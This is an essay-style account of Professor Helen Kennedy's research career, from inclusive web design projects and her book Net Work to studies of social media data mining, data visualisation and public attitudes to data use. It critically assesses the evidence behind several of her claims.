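# Helen Kennedy: career and research, from web design to digital society

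## Education, the University of East London and research on web designers, to 2012

Helen Kennedy is Professor of Digital Society at the University of Sheffield, in England, and directs the Digital Good Network, which researches what a good digital society would look like. She studies how people experience digital technology in everyday life, and how class, gender, race and disability affect that experience. Much of her later research concerns datafication, the process of turning more and more of everyday life into digital data that organisations collect and act on. She has done most of her research in funded projects, both as principal investigator (the project's leader) and as co-investigator (a named partner in a project that someone else leads). The grant sums given here went to whole teams.

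### Training

Kennedy took a first-class degree in English and American Studies at the University of Birmingham and later an MA at its Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies, according to her University of Sheffield staff profile, *Professor Helen Kennedy FBA FacSS (she/her)*. Richard Hoggart founded the Centre in 1964. Under him and his successor, Stuart Hall, its researchers treated television, magazines, pop music and youth styles as serious subjects, and wanted to know how class, and later race and gender, shaped what people made of the culture around them.

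She also worked outside universities, including a few years with street children in Paraguay, where she adapted the methods of Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who taught adults to read by having them discuss and question their own circumstances. In the UK she worked for the Workers' Educational Association, a charity that runs courses for adults. She also worked as a web designer and new media project manager, so she already knew the job when she began studying web designers.

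### East London and technobiography

Kennedy spent 11 years at the University of East London (UEL). Academia Europaea's *Helen Kennedy* lists her as Principal Lecturer in Interactive Media there from 1996 to 2008. She founded UEL's digital media programme, one of the earliest in the UK, and later ran a group of BA and MA courses in the same field. She also took her doctorate at UEL, in 2002. Her thesis, "Digits and Subjects: Autobiographies of Multimedia and Identity", falls between cultural studies and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other.

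In these years Kennedy was developing a method called technobiography, a term that first appeared in *Cyborg Lives? Women's Technobiographies*, a collection she co-edited in 2001. A technobiography is a life story told through a person's dealings with technology. In her abstract for *Biography* (vol. 26, no. 1, University of Hawaii Press, 2003), Kennedy wrote that the method is valuable because it gives access to what it feels like to live through certain digital experiences.

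That journal issue was about online lives, and its other five articles all examined web diaries, personal home pages or similar sites. Kennedy wanted researchers to study both these representations of the self and the people who made them, including where they worked, what they could afford and who taught them to use a computer. She drew on two of her own projects, one about a group of black working-class women who returned to education through computer-based distance learning, and the other about social relations inside a digital multimedia production centre. Life stories like these cannot show how common an experience is, and Kennedy claimed only that they contribute to a fuller picture.

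The second project was closer to the work that followed, since it concerned people who make digital media. For the rest of the decade, Kennedy alternated between studying users whom the web served badly and studying the people who built it.

### Project @pple

Web accessibility means designing websites so that disabled people can use them. In the 2000s most of the experts who promoted it specialised in sensory or physical disability, and people with learning disabilities got much less attention. (Some of the research below uses "intellectual disability" for the same thing.)

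Project @pple was an attempt to address that. It ran from January 2004 to December 2005 with about £250,000 from two UK research councils, and Kennedy was a co-investigator. The partners included the charity Mencap and the software company Macromedia. The team wanted people with learning disabilities to find and produce information online, and to use it to speak up for themselves.

The main product was a web-based learning system for young people with moderate to severe learning difficulties, many of whom could not read. Members of the team described it in *Exploring the challenges of developing digital literacy* (2015), an article they wrote while still building the system, long before the article's online publication date. A teacher opened the site and typed in the learner's number. The learner then chose one picture from a set of six and another from a second set, which together served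 as a password. Next, the learner chose an activity, such as adding coins up to a given sum or matching a face to a spoken emotion. Afterwards the learner rated the activity by clicking on a happy, neutral or unhappy face, and the software used the rating to help choose what to offer next time. In a separate part of the system, learners made a "Passport" of photographs and scans about themselves for carers and teachers to consult, with headings such as things they could do on their own.

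One of the project's classroom studies casts doubt on the hope behind the design, that learners could work with as little help as possible. Bunning, Heath and Minnion (2010) filmed pupils with severe intellectual disability using computers in a special secondary school and analysed five cases in detail. Teachers took significantly more turns in the exchanges than pupils did, and mostly made requests. The pupils had few openings to contribute, a problem that better software alone would not have fixed. The sample was small, but the researchers noted the same pattern in other studies of classroom talk, and they concluded that what a pupil does at the computer is inseparable from how the teacher talks.

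Kennedy was the project's new media specialist, working with academics from quite different fields, and was not an author of the classroom study. In *ICTs and learning disability*, Williams, Bunning and Kennedy (2007) compared the theoretical ideas that each partner had brought to the project and looked for common ground.

### Inclusive New Media Design

Kennedy led the next project herself. Inclusive New Media Design (INMD) ran from May 2007 to August 2009, with £250,000 from the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Her fellow researchers were Siobhan Thomas of UEL and Simon Evans, a research consultant. In 2008, during the project, Kennedy moved to the University of Leeds as Senior Lecturer in New Media, where she stayed until her appointment at Sheffield in 2014.

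This time the subjects were web designers. According to the University of Leeds' *Inclusive web design*, the premise was that influencing designers would make the web more accessible. The team recruited 31 experienced web professionals and followed them for 18 months through questionnaires, interviews, emails and the designers' own blogs and websites. The project included nine training workshops. Leeds counts all 31 designers as attending, but the team's own account, Inclusive New Media Design's *about us*, counts 28, plus three who only talked to the researchers about their work. The project also employed 29 people with learning disabilities to test websites, and testers came to four of the workshops.

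Most of the designers had not known at the start that people with learning disabilities were among their users. The official Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) were little help. They come from the Web Accessibility Initiative, part of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical specifications. Most participants found the guidelines' language too complex. The team also reported in its Inclusive New Media Design findings that the guidelines did not cover people whose learning disabilities were more than mild. The accessibility laws that followed the guidelines had the same gap, so a company faced no legal consequences for shutting these people out of its website.

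The findings also explain why this group is harder to design for than, say, blind users. A designer can mark up a page for a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, without sighted visitors noticing. The tidier code also benefits the client, because it often lifts the site in search results. The changes that help this group, such as large type, plain sentences, and menus with few choices at each level but more levels to click through, alter the page for every visitor. One participant thought such changes made a site easier for everyone, and the team agreed about some of them.

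The designers most valued watching people use websites. "There is nothing more effective than getting actual users to test your products," one said. The researchers also wanted designers to learn directly from users, because learning disabilities vary so much that general rules are hard to write, and because checklists encourage box-ticking. The techniques they supported were simple: pictures alongside text, bigger fonts, simpler wording, and a plain version of a page next to the elaborate one.

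Kennedy reported in *The successful self-regulation of web designers*, an article for the journal *ephemera*, that every participant took some action afterwards. Some simplified layouts or checked old work, and others joined accessibility boards or blogged about what they had learnt. But after six months back at work, some told the team that they lacked the power to change things for these users. Clients, line managers and copywriters made many of the decisions. The researchers substantially revised their original premise, concluding that they needed to reach those people too.

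### The claim about international guidance

According to Kennedy's University of Sheffield profile, this research made the web more inclusive of people with mild learning disabilities "through changes to international web accessibility ...". In a first-person account of the work in the same profile, Kennedy lists the Web Accessibility Initiative among her collaborators but does not repeat the claim about guidance.

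Leeds submitted the research as one of three impact case studies from its communication and media unit to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's 2014 assessment of university research, which also graded the effects of research outside universities. The statement that accompanied the case studies, the University of Leeds' *Impact template (REF3a)*, describes a project about spreading good practice among web designers. It acknowledges that the team assessed impact six months after the workshops and that the original plan did not include longer-term tracking. Leeds' summary of the project also places the effect in the practice of the designers who took part. It mentions guidance on learning disability within the existing guidelines only as one of several actions that would improve matters.

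In January 2015, after the assessment, Lee (2015) wrote to the W3C's task force on cognitive accessibility to recommend INMD as a project that "looks good", adding that he had not explored it in detail and would try to get the researchers to contribute. He passed on a summary in which one of them wrote that web accessibility standards did not include this group. That message would be odd if the project had already changed the standards in a way the task force knew about, but it doesn't rule out a smaller change, for instance in the advisory material around the guidelines. The claim about guidance is Sheffield's, and neither the Leeds summary nor the template names a guideline that changed. The evidence for an effect on the 31 designers is much better, though it comes largely from the designers themselves.

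Sheffield adds that most of the case studies in the Leeds submission received the top grade of four stars. REF's *View submission* lists the impact result as 63.3% four-star and 36.7% three-star. These figures cover the whole submission, so they do not show how the assessors graded Kennedy's case.

### *Net Work*

Kennedy also drew on the designers in INMD for an argument about work in *Net Work: Ethics and Values in Web Design*, published in November 2011 with a 2012 copyright date. The book began from a gap in the research identified in its second chapter, *A Framework for Thinking about Web Design* (Kennedy, 2012). Scholars of design and of media production had mostly ignored web design, although it involves both. Her main claim, as stated in *NEW BOOK*, her announcement to AoIR's mailing list of internet researchers, is that ethics runs all through web design. She traced this to the ideal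 of a medium open to everybody, held by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, and to the values that individual designers bring to the job.

The argument starts with how web design became a profession. In the early years anyone could do it in any way they liked. Recognisable job titles followed, then a set of core skills and shared standards. But web design never acquired a professional body or a code of ethics, so nobody could bar a bad designer from practising. Kennedy's *ephemera* article, which covers much of the same ground as the book's chapters on standards and accessibility, explains that designers instead regulated themselves and one another.

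Her best case is web standards. In 1998 Netscape and Microsoft each had about half of the browser market, and their browsers were deliberately incompatible. A page that worked in one could look broken in the other, so designers built several versions of the same site and clients paid for them. A small group of leading designers founded the Web Standards Project to make both companies follow the W3C's specifications. Among other practices, they promoted keeping a page's content and visual style in separate files, so that any browser, phone or screen reader could access the content. The companies were competing for users and at first found the idea of following shared specifications bizarre. They gradually accepted it, though no law or regulator required them to.

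Former members of the group disagreed about how complete the victory was. Andy Clarke told Kennedy that the techniques were "done and dusted", but Molly Holzschlag, who had once led the group, thought too few working designers had adopted them.

Accessibility is a harder case for Kennedy because it had official guidelines from the start, and laws as well. She therefore had to show that the laws were not the main reason designers built accessible sites. In the United States the relevant rule covered only federal websites. British law required "reasonable adjustments", which an airline could meet by offering a telephone line to people who could not use its booking site. The law applied to the site's owner, never to the designer, and very few cases had reached a court anywhere. When the INMD team asked some participants what had first made them want to build accessible sites, only one mentioned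 the law. The others talked about disabled users' difficulties or about a web that should be open to all. In a small survey that Kennedy ran in the north of England, 48 of 49 designers and developers said they aimed to make accessible sites.

These numbers need care because the INMD participants had volunteered for up to seven days of workshops, unpaid if they were freelance, and so were bound to be keener than most. It is also easy for a designer to tick a box saying that they aim for accessibility. Kennedy's evidence shows that the ideal had spread widely through the trade. It is less informative about how many sites met that ideal, and she did not claim that the web was accessible.

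Kennedy called the book's fifth chapter "The Fragile Ethics of Web Accessibility", probably because a designer's good intentions were so easily defeated. Her article lists many obstacles. A client may not care about accessibility, or may want something inaccessible. The project may run out of money or time. The designer has no way to meet disabled users, and there were no proper guidelines for learning disabilities. If accessibility depends mainly on designers' consciences, it is dropped whenever someone with more power than the designer wants something else, and nobody has to answer for it.

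### Self-blame and social criticism

In defending self-regulation, Kennedy disagreed with other scholars of creative work. Many of them drew on the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, which holds that governments rule less by giving orders than by getting people to manage themselves in the way the government needs. On this view, creative workers prize their freedom so much that they exploit themselves. Kennedy retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's example of a group of workers whom IBM had dismissed. They first said that the company had betrayed them, then blamed global competition, and finally blamed themselves for not having learnt new skills or set up on their own.

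In Kennedy's account, Angela McRobbie, who studies the cultural industries, argues that creative workers who move from one short job to the next have no fixed workplace, so workplace politics hardly develops. Workers look for private ways to cope and blame themselves when these fail. This self-blame greatly benefits the new capitalism because it ensures "the absence of social critique".

Kennedy replied that this treats different kinds of self-blame as the same. A fashion designer who blames herself when her business fails is taking on a fault that may lie with the economy, whereas a web designer who blames herself for excluding disabled people is judging both her work and society against an idea of how society should be, and finding that both fall short. In that case, Kennedy wrote, "self-blame *is* social critique". She also denied that these workers were isolated, since they commented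 on each other's code, shared their knowledge for free and argued in public about whether accessibility should be a legal duty.

The distinction is good, but the quotations she used to support it are weak. One designer said after a session with testers that he had realised his questions were stupid. Another said that she had failed that day because her planning was too vague. Both sound like professionals annoyed at a badly prepared meeting, and Kennedy herself turns that annoyance into a criticism of society. She had better evidence in the same article. McRobbie worried that workers can no longer see the structures that hold them back, but the INMD designers could see them, and named the clients, the budgets and the missing guidelines.

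Those who side with McRobbie could reply that freelancers gave up days of paid work to learn a skill, and that several said they came to improve their professional practice. Kennedy herself cites two scholars who see unpaid work on open-source software this way, as training that workers provide at their own expense for the benefit of future employers. Whether the workshops were self-exploitation or commitment depends a good deal on who gained from them, and both the designers and the disabled users probably did.

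Kennedy wrote that she was not celebrating the absence of state regulation, and she allowed that better regulation might have produced better accessibility. The book's last chapter, *Hope and the Ethical Future of Web Design* (Kennedy, 2012), defends its hopeful tone as a deliberate strategy for critical intervention. Her argument against McRobbie and Sennett was only that self-regulation sometimes does some good, and the Web Standards Project is enough to establish that.

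## From Leeds to Sheffield: social media data mining and data visualisation, 2012 to 2023

When *Net Work* came out, Kennedy had been at Leeds for three years, and her subject was shifting from the people who make websites to the data that websites and platforms collect. One chapter of the book had already treated users' activity on websites as free labour. On social media, that activity also leaves a record, which organisations had begun to study. Social media data mining means collecting and analysing what people post and do on these platforms to learn about them. In 2012 Kennedy published an article about one form of it, sentiment analysis, in which software estimates whether a post is favourable or hostile. She also joined a £21,000 scoping study of public engagement in Leeds. In one of the study's three parts, reported in *Public Engagement and Culture of Expertise*, Coleman, Firmstone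 and colleagues examined the claims people were making for digital data.

### Two councils and a museums group

Enthusiasts said that social media would reveal what whole populations thought and felt in real time, and Google and Facebook had the data and staff to try. Kennedy wanted to know whether a city council could do something similar for the public good at a time of budget cuts. In 2013 she led a six-month, £22,330 project on the question, with two city councils and a museums group as partners. A second museums group declined to join because its staff already read local forums and their own Facebook and Twitter pages, and thought that was enough.

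The team used action research, in which researchers work on a practical problem with the people who have it and study what happens. The writers the team cited for this method included Paulo Freire, whose methods Kennedy had adapted in Paraguay. The software they tried with their partners ranged from free websites to Meltwater Buzz, which cost about £7,000 a year.

Kennedy, Moss and colleagues (2014), in *Digital Data Analysis, Public Engagement and the Social Life of Methods*, reported finding surprisingly little data on local subjects. Searches on several topics returned few results or none, even after the team added slang and better keywords. One reason was that DataSift, which gathers posts from many platforms, did not search city forums or the comments on regional newspapers' websites, where residents were likely to discuss local affairs. Few posts carry a reliable location, so restricting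 a search to one city also excluded posts by many people who lived there. At one point an account director at a software company adjusted the company's tool to cover a forum the team had pointed out. The results improved, but the tool still missed residents who talked elsewhere.

The software also counted in ways its users could not see. One of the two commercial tools counted every comment below a newspaper story but not the story itself, while the other counted the whole page as a single item, so a story with 200 comments would be either 200 items or one, depending on the tool.

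A company that misjudges its customers this way may lose some sales, but a council that misjudges its residents could cut a service they need. The team concluded that councils should use data mining only to supplement consultations, citizens' panels and petitions.

Staff at the partner organisations mostly agreed. After a workshop on the software, the researchers carried out 13 interviews, about half of them with people who had attended. In *Knowing your publics*, Moss, Kennedy and colleagues (2015) sorted the possible uses into four: tracking how far the council's messages travelled, protecting its reputation, handling enquiries, and consulting people about policy. Tracking was already under way. Consultation aroused enthusiasm but was the hardest to do. One officer hoped it would show what residents were saying if they could not be bothered to fill in the form for a budget consultation.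 Moss and colleagues saw a democratic dilemma, because the cuts made it more important for councils to listen to the public but left them less money to do so.

It is hard to judge how much the partners really wanted these tools. In *Balancing the potential and problems of digital methods through action research*, Kennedy, Moss and Birchall (2014) admitted that they felt responsible for giving their partners results, and that this sometimes led them to set critical questions aside. The partners came to see that the data was partial but still wanted to use it, and the researchers thought they had helped create that wish. The project is therefore better evidence of the software's faults than of the demand for it.

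The team then asked whether the public could use data mining for itself. People would first need access to the tools and the skills to run them. They would also need to be able to inspect how the tools work, which open-source code or regulation might allow. Finally, they would have to take part in the analysis to learn about themselves as a group, whereas at present experts use it to track them. Because the same techniques serve surveillance and control, Kennedy and colleagues left open whether community groups and activists should want to use them.

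### *Post, Mine, Repeat*

In February 2014 Kennedy began an Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) fellowship of about £170,000, which funded her next book, *Post, Mine, Repeat* (Kennedy, 2016). The book draws on the experiments with public bodies, interviews with companies that sell social media data mining and with their clients, and focus groups with social media users.

Critics of data mining mostly focused on states and large corporations. The book's subtitle is *Social Media Data Mining Becomes Ordinary*, and by "ordinary" Kennedy meant that data mining had also become routine inside "the organisations that make up the fabric of everyday life", as she put it in her announcement to AoIR. Its use there raises different concerns. A council communications officer who counts retweets is hardly spying, but the count may still influence what the council does next.

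Kennedy argued that the spread of data mining creates "new data relations", characterised in part by a widespread desire for numbers. Some participants in the Leeds project showed this desire when they preferred the simplest free websites, whose analysis was very superficial, because, as one said, "it gives you something rather than nothing".

The book argues that old and new concerns, power and resistance, exist together in an unstable and contradictory way. Kennedy did not conclude that data mining is only a means of control, and she included a chapter on doing good with data. Her overall argument is probably true, but almost any evidence would fit it. The detail about particular organisations is the stronger contribution, and José van Dijck, who studies social media platforms, praised it in her endorsement.

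The chapter "Fair game?" is about users, and Kennedy also published an article on their views, "On fairness". Fairness is a wider test than privacy, because someone who posts in public has given up some privacy but can still object to who collects the post or what they do with it. Kennedy later studied the subject on a larger scale in her research programme Living With Data.

The publisher's page for *Post, Mine, Repeat* quotes two favourable reviews. Alisha Karabinus, in the journal *Convergence*, liked that each chapter ends with the pros and cons of the methods it covers, and thought this would keep the book relevant as platforms changed. Daniel Keyes, in *PsycCRITIQUES*, recommended it to readers "seeking a snapshot of scholarship", which is limited praise because a snapshot of such a fast-moving field soon goes out of date.

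### Sheffield and the Digital Society Network

Kennedy moved to the University of Sheffield in November 2014, during the fellowship, as Faculty Research Chair in Digital Society. There she directed the Digital Society Network, a loose group of researchers, mainly social scientists, who study digital technology. The network brought together people from different departments, invited them to bid for its funding, helped them win larger grants, and organised public talks. *Vacancy* (Kennedy, 2017) advertised a two-year research post with the network, much of which involved preparing funding applications.

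Kennedy's University of Sheffield profile lists her as director of the Digital Society Network from 2012 to 2020, but the start date is almost certainly wrong because she was still at Leeds in 2012. The network may have been quite new when she moved. According to the University of Sheffield Information School's *Digital Society Network Event* (2014), a meeting on 21 November 2014 followed a launch event and a "research incubator". Kennedy probably took over when she arrived or soon afterwards. On 3 November 2014 she was inviting papers for a conference that the network would host, and by 2017 she was using the title of director.

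Kennedy organised the Data Power conference, held in Sheffield in June 2015, with Jo Bates and Ysabel Gerrard. Her call for papers began with the grand promises of the time, such as that the numbers speak for themselves. She then asked what harm came with them in the form of control, discrimination and "social sorting", and whether people could do anything about it. She did not welcome papers that ignored critical, social questions. Deffor (2014) forwarded the call to an open-data mailing list in *DATA POWER conference CfP, 22nd & 23rd June 2015, Sheffield, UK*. The conference became a series, and the next two were held in Ottawa in 2017 and Bremen in 2019 (Data Power conference, *About the conference*).

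### Seeing Data

Kennedy had brought another project, Seeing Data, with her from Leeds. The councils and the museums group had what the team called "visceral reactions" to the charts that the data mining software produced, and she wanted to find out why. Data visualisation means showing data as charts, maps or other images, and it is the main way non-experts see data. The project ran from January 2014 to March 2015 with £280,000 from the AHRC. Kennedy's partners were Rosemary Lucy Hill, a sociologist at Leeds, William Allen of Oxford's Migration Observatory, and Andy Kirk, a freelance visualisation specialist.

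Most earlier studies of whether a chart works came from computing and tested how quickly or accurately people read it, or how well they remembered it. They included little about who those people were. In *Engaging with (big) data visualizations*, Kennedy, Hill and colleagues (2016) objected that "people are not lab rats" and turned to research on media audiences. In the 1970s Stuart Hall, who led the Birmingham centre where Kennedy took her MA, had argued that viewers may take a different meaning from a television programme than its makers put into it, depending on their class and education, among other things. The team expected people's interpretations of charts to vary in the same way.

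They ran nine focus groups with 46 people aged 11 to 70, including an art class, an open-data group, young farmers and migrants from Eastern Europe. In the week before their session, participants kept a diary of the charts they came across. In the two-hour session, they looked at eight visualisations for as long as they wanted, marked on a grid whether they had liked each one and learnt from it, and then discussed them. Three of the eight were about migration, the project's case study. Afterwards, seven participants kept diaries for another month and gave interviews about them.

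From this material the researchers drew six factors that affect how people engage with a visualisation:

- its subject matter
- its source, or where people find it
- their beliefs and opinions
- the time they have
- their emotions
- their confidence and skills

People who lacked confidence with charts could still engage with them if the subject interested them. Chris, an agricultural worker with no qualifications, took no interest in any of the eight visualisations and said charts on the news were there "to confuse you", but he took time over the ones in *The Farmer's Guide*. The source mattered because it affected trust. Some people trusted the migration charts because they carried the University of Oxford's logo, and the diarists tended to trust whatever appeared in their usual newspaper. Some participants liked charts that confirmed what they believed. Others enjoyed being surprised, like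 the IT worker who had not realised that people born in Ireland were for decades the UK's largest immigrant group.

The researchers thought lack of time was partly a matter of gender. Seven of the nine people who said they lacked time to look at visualisations were women, and the women put this down to family and home. The skills needed to read visualisations included language. Three women born in Pakistan struggled with charts labelled in English. After they had left to collect their children, two others in the group told the researchers that they would have got a different picture in the women's first language.

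These examples are convincing, but they do not show how much each factor matters, and some rest on very few people. Women made up 27 of the 46 participants, so seven out of nine is only weak evidence. The researchers also acknowledged that they had recruited more people who were likely to be interested in data, images or migration than people who were not. Five of the seven long-term diarists had degrees, and most read the *Guardian*.

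Kennedy and colleagues wanted a broader idea of what makes a visualisation effective, and listed 13 possible definitions, from learning something new to feeling empathy for the people in the data. They were right that speed is a poor measure for a chart read for pleasure. But one of their definitions is provoking a strong emotional response, and their example is a *New York Times* chart of film takings that one participant found a pleasure and another called "just a mess". A definition under which both reactions count as success is of little help to a designer. The researchers argued that effectiveness depends on the purpose and the setting, and that no checklist could guarantee it. Kennedy explained the findings to designers in *Views from ‘Seeing Data’ research (Part 1)*, on Kirk's website.

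### Feelings and the look of objectivity

Of the six factors, emotion got the most attention in Kennedy's later work. Two participants who saw the migration charts thought about how it must feel to arrive in Britain and read its headlines. One said she felt guilty, and the other was ashamed to be British. Some people felt confused at first glance and looked no further. In "The Feeling of Numbers", an article for the journal *Sociology*, Kennedy and Hill treated emotion as part of how people make sense of data. This goes against the common idea that people use numbers to keep feelings out. *The Public Life of Data* (2021), a study of how general audiences engage with charts online, cites the article and names emotion as one of the aspects that need more research.

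Kennedy, Hill, Allen and Giorgia Aiello examined why charts look neutral, even though they can stir up feelings, in "The work that visualisation conventions do", also from 2016. Design conventions such as plain shapes, tidy layouts and a line naming the data source make a chart look objective, although somebody has chosen what to count and how to show it. The Leeds project had met this problem in its software, which could request a large amount of data from Twitter and then chart it as if that many results had turned up naturally. Some readers do question how charts are made. One Seeing Data diarist, looking at a graphic about the number of people in slavery, wondered how anyone had got the figures and how many people they missed.

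### Charts and stock images in the news

From 2016 to 2019 Kennedy was a co-investigator on INDVIL (Innovative Data Visualisation and Visual-Numeric Literacy), a project funded by the Norwegian Research Council. Her profile lists a combined total of about £1 million for INDVIL and a second Norwegian project, on visualisation in the news. Part of INDVIL dealt with newsrooms, so she was again studying the people who make things as well as those who use them. In *Data visualisations*, a chapter for *The Data Journalism Handbook*, Kennedy and her colleagues compared the newsroom results with those of Seeing Data. People in newsrooms differed in how they saw visualisations and what they used them for, and audiences varied just as much in how they made sense of them. If makers and readers both vary like this, a single test of whether a chart works looks even less plausible.

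INDVIL led to *Data Visualization in Society* (2020), a collection that Kennedy edited with Martin Engebretsen for Amsterdam University Press. Its introduction is about how graphs, charts and maps relate to "meanings, feelings, engagements", which were also the concerns of Seeing Data. Kennedy contributed to a chapter on whether visualisation makes the news more transparent.

Her next project on the subject, Generic Visuals in the News, ran from 2020 to 2023 with about £730,000 from the AHRC, again with Kennedy as a co-investigator. Generic visuals are the stock photos and simple charts that news outlets use repeatedly and that people rarely pay much attention to. The team wanted to know what part they play in forming publics, a question Kennedy had first asked about data mining software at Leeds. In an article on coverage of Covid-19, she and her colleagues argued that the constant repetition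 of such images invokes "banal belonging", a sense of belonging so routine that people barely notice it.

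## Living With Data: what people in the UK think of the use of their data, 2018 to 2024

While she was working on charts in the news, Kennedy returned to what non-experts think organisations should do with data about them, a subject from the chapter on users in *Post, Mine, Repeat*. In *Living with Data*, Kennedy (2018) argued for asking them, because activists who want to use data for social justice have little research on everyday experience and so rely on a technical elite to judge what would be just. She wanted non-experts to say for themselves what would help them live better with data.

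Kennedy, Robin Steedman and Rhianne Jones studied trust in research funded by the BBC. Their participants included older people and younger people with mild learning disabilities, who did not fully understand the "data uses" under discussion (Kennedy and her colleagues' shorthand for how institutions collect, analyse and share data about people). These participants still had strong and mostly negative views, as Taylor, Kennedy and Oman (2023) recalled in *Challenging assumptions about the relationship between awareness of and attitudes to data*. Explaining data uses better may therefore not change what people think of them.

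Kennedy took this up on a larger scale as principal investigator of Living With Data, which ran from 2019 to 2021 with about £300,000 from the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social policy research. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Living with data*, existing polls dealt with single issues and gave only snapshots of opinion. The team covered three parts of the public sector: welfare, health and public service media. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, and the BBC were partners.

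The researchers wanted reactions to real systems, so they wrote and illustrated accounts of six, which Living With Data later published:

- BBC Box, a prototype that gathered a person's viewing and listening data and let them decide who could see it
- BBC Own It, an app that advised children as they used their phones
- Confirm Your Identity, an online check for people claiming Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit
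- Dynamic Trust Hub, a DWP project on further identity checks
- the NHS Covid-19 Data Store, which brought together data for organisations managing the pandemic
- an NHS research project on antibiotic prescribing

Staff at the BBC and the DWP chose the first four examples. Both DWP examples were about proving who you are. Examples about detecting fraud or deciding claims would probably have caused more argument.

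### The review of earlier research

The team began by reviewing existing research. According to the University of Sheffield, they concentrated on about 100 empirical studies from the previous five years, out of hundreds of references. They left out research on children, which was beyond their remit, and on health, which other reviews already covered well.

Kennedy, Oman and colleagues reported in *Public understanding and perceptions of data practices* (2020) that studies had repeatedly found people worried about the use of their data, though many of the same people also saw benefits. Some results seemed to conflict. For instance, people trusted the police with their data but did not trust automated decisions in criminal justice. People who kept using a service had not necessarily accepted what it did with their data, since many felt they could not control it anyway. Some researchers call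 this digital resignation.

The reviewers also warned that a study's questions, its methods and even its authors' politics affect its results. They advised policymakers to look beyond headline findings, and that advice applies to their own survey too.

### The survey of 2,000 adults

Earlier researchers had mostly measured either what people knew about data uses or how they felt about them. Taylor, Kennedy and Oman measured both in an online survey in September and October 2020. They recruited a sample to match UK adults on gender, age, income and disability, then added more LGBTQ+ people, people from ethnic minorities, people born abroad and people on Universal Credit. They dropped anyone who typed gibberish into the text boxes or finished in under seven and a half minutes, which left 2,000 respondents.

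Respondents first judged 19 statements true or false, or said they did not know. More than half (56%) wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy will not share their data without permission. The researchers were not always sure of the answers. They took one item, on whether any organisations track people's eye movements online, from an earlier survey that counted it as false. Some of the team doubted that it was false, and 48% of respondents said it was true.

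The researchers then told everyone the correct answers and asked how far they agreed with ten opinions. Most wanted more control over their data (83%) and wanted to know who had access to it (83%). About half (52%) agreed that collecting and analysing data can be good for society, though only 12% agreed strongly.

Sixty per cent of respondents rejected the statement "I support corporate profit-making from personal data". The University of Sheffield's *Majority of public don't want use of their personal data to result* reports that only 5% of people support companies profiting from personal data. The 60% figure is safer to quote, because the 5% is hard to reconcile with the article, in which 17% of respondents belonged to a group that agreed with nearly every statement, including the one about profit. Perhaps the 5% counts only strong support.

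To compare awareness with attitudes, the researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by their whole pattern of answers. It assumes that a sample contains a few hidden types of respondent, each with its own likelihood of giving each answer. Software estimates the size of each type and how its members tend to answer, adjusting these estimates until they best fit the real answers. It then assigns each respondent to the type they most resemble. The researchers choose the number of types and name them, but don't define them in advance. Taylor and colleagues tried every number from two to ten. None was clearly best statistically, so they chose four, which gave easily interpreted results and reasonably large groups.

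The researchers grouped respondents once by awareness and once by attitudes. In the awareness groups, the Aware mostly answered correctly, Believers tended to call every statement true, Disbelievers tended to call statements false, and Don't knows mostly said they did not know. In the attitude groups, the Critical felt strongly that data uses were a problem, and the Cautious felt the same way, but less strongly. The Neutral neither agreed nor disagreed, and the Agree group agreed with almost everything, even statements that contradicted each other.

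| Awareness class | Share of sample | Critical | Cautious | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 25% | 46% | 31% | 9% | 14% |
| Believers | 38% | 37% | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| Disbelievers | 14% | 20% | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Don't knows | 23% | 34% | 41% | 19% | 7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 36% | 34% | 13% | 17% |

(The Cautious figures for the Aware and the Disbelievers are what is left after the other three columns. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

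### The deficit model

The deficit model is the assumption that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, and that information will win their trust. Taylor and colleagues found that two popular remedies for distrust rest on this assumption: transparency, which gives people better information about data uses, and data literacy, which gives them better skills for understanding that information. In fact, 46% of the Aware were Critical, compared with 36% of everyone and 20% of Disbelievers, although the deficit model implies that the Aware should have been the most content.

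The researchers concluded that the problem is how organisations use data. People who know what happens to their data dislike some of it, so organisations need to become more trustworthy before they can expect more trust. Taylor and colleagues drew on Ruha Benjamin, an American sociologist who studied Black people's involvement in health projects. Benjamin objected to the idea that informing people leads them to consent, because some people understand fully and still say no, which she called "informed refusal".

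Most respondents had asked for more information. The researchers supported organisations giving it to them, but did not expect it to reduce concern.

The result is evidence against the deficit model, but the summary "people who know more worry more" overstates it. 77% of the Aware were worried to some degree (Critical and Cautious combined), as were 75% of the Don't knows, though the Aware were more often strongly worried. The Disbelievers were much less likely to be worried, at 54%, and they made up only a seventh of the sample.

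A survey at one point in time also cannot show what causes what. Learning about data uses may make people more critical, but people who are already suspicious may read more about the subject, or something else, such as an interest in politics, may make people both better informed and more critical. The deficit model is a claim about what would happen if people learnt more, so the best test would be to inform only some people, chosen at random. The team could have done this by giving the correct answers to only some respondents, but gave them to everybody.

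Careless answering could also explain part of the pattern. The researchers accepted that some people in the Agree group may have ticked the same box all the way down the page to finish quickly. Anyone who did that throughout would look both unaware and uncritical.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Respondents were slightly better qualified than the population as a whole. The true-or-false questions measured general awareness that things happen, not detailed understanding, so the researchers called their best-informed class Aware. They also noted that another team might have called the Critical group cynical, and that only interviews could establish why people answered as they did.

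### What later official surveys add

Government surveys since then have found the same worries as Living With Data. In the fourth wave of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's regular tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), 54% of nearly 5,000 online respondents named organisations selling data for profit as one of the main risks. People over 55 tended to be the most concerned, as in Kennedy's survey.

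The tracker also included an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary data-sharing schemes. The organisations sharing and receiving the data accounted for over 70% of their choices, the safeguards for 15% and the purpose for 12%. People were more likely to choose a scheme if it involved the NHS and less likely if it involved a big technology company. This fits a finding in the University of Sheffield's *New survey finds high level of public concern over use of their personal data* that people sometimes distrust an organisation or a whole sector whatever it does with data, which the team had called challenging. It complicates the team's advice, because a distrusted organisation could improve how it uses data and get little credit. But the purposes in the experiment were quite vague, and more specific ones might have mattered more.

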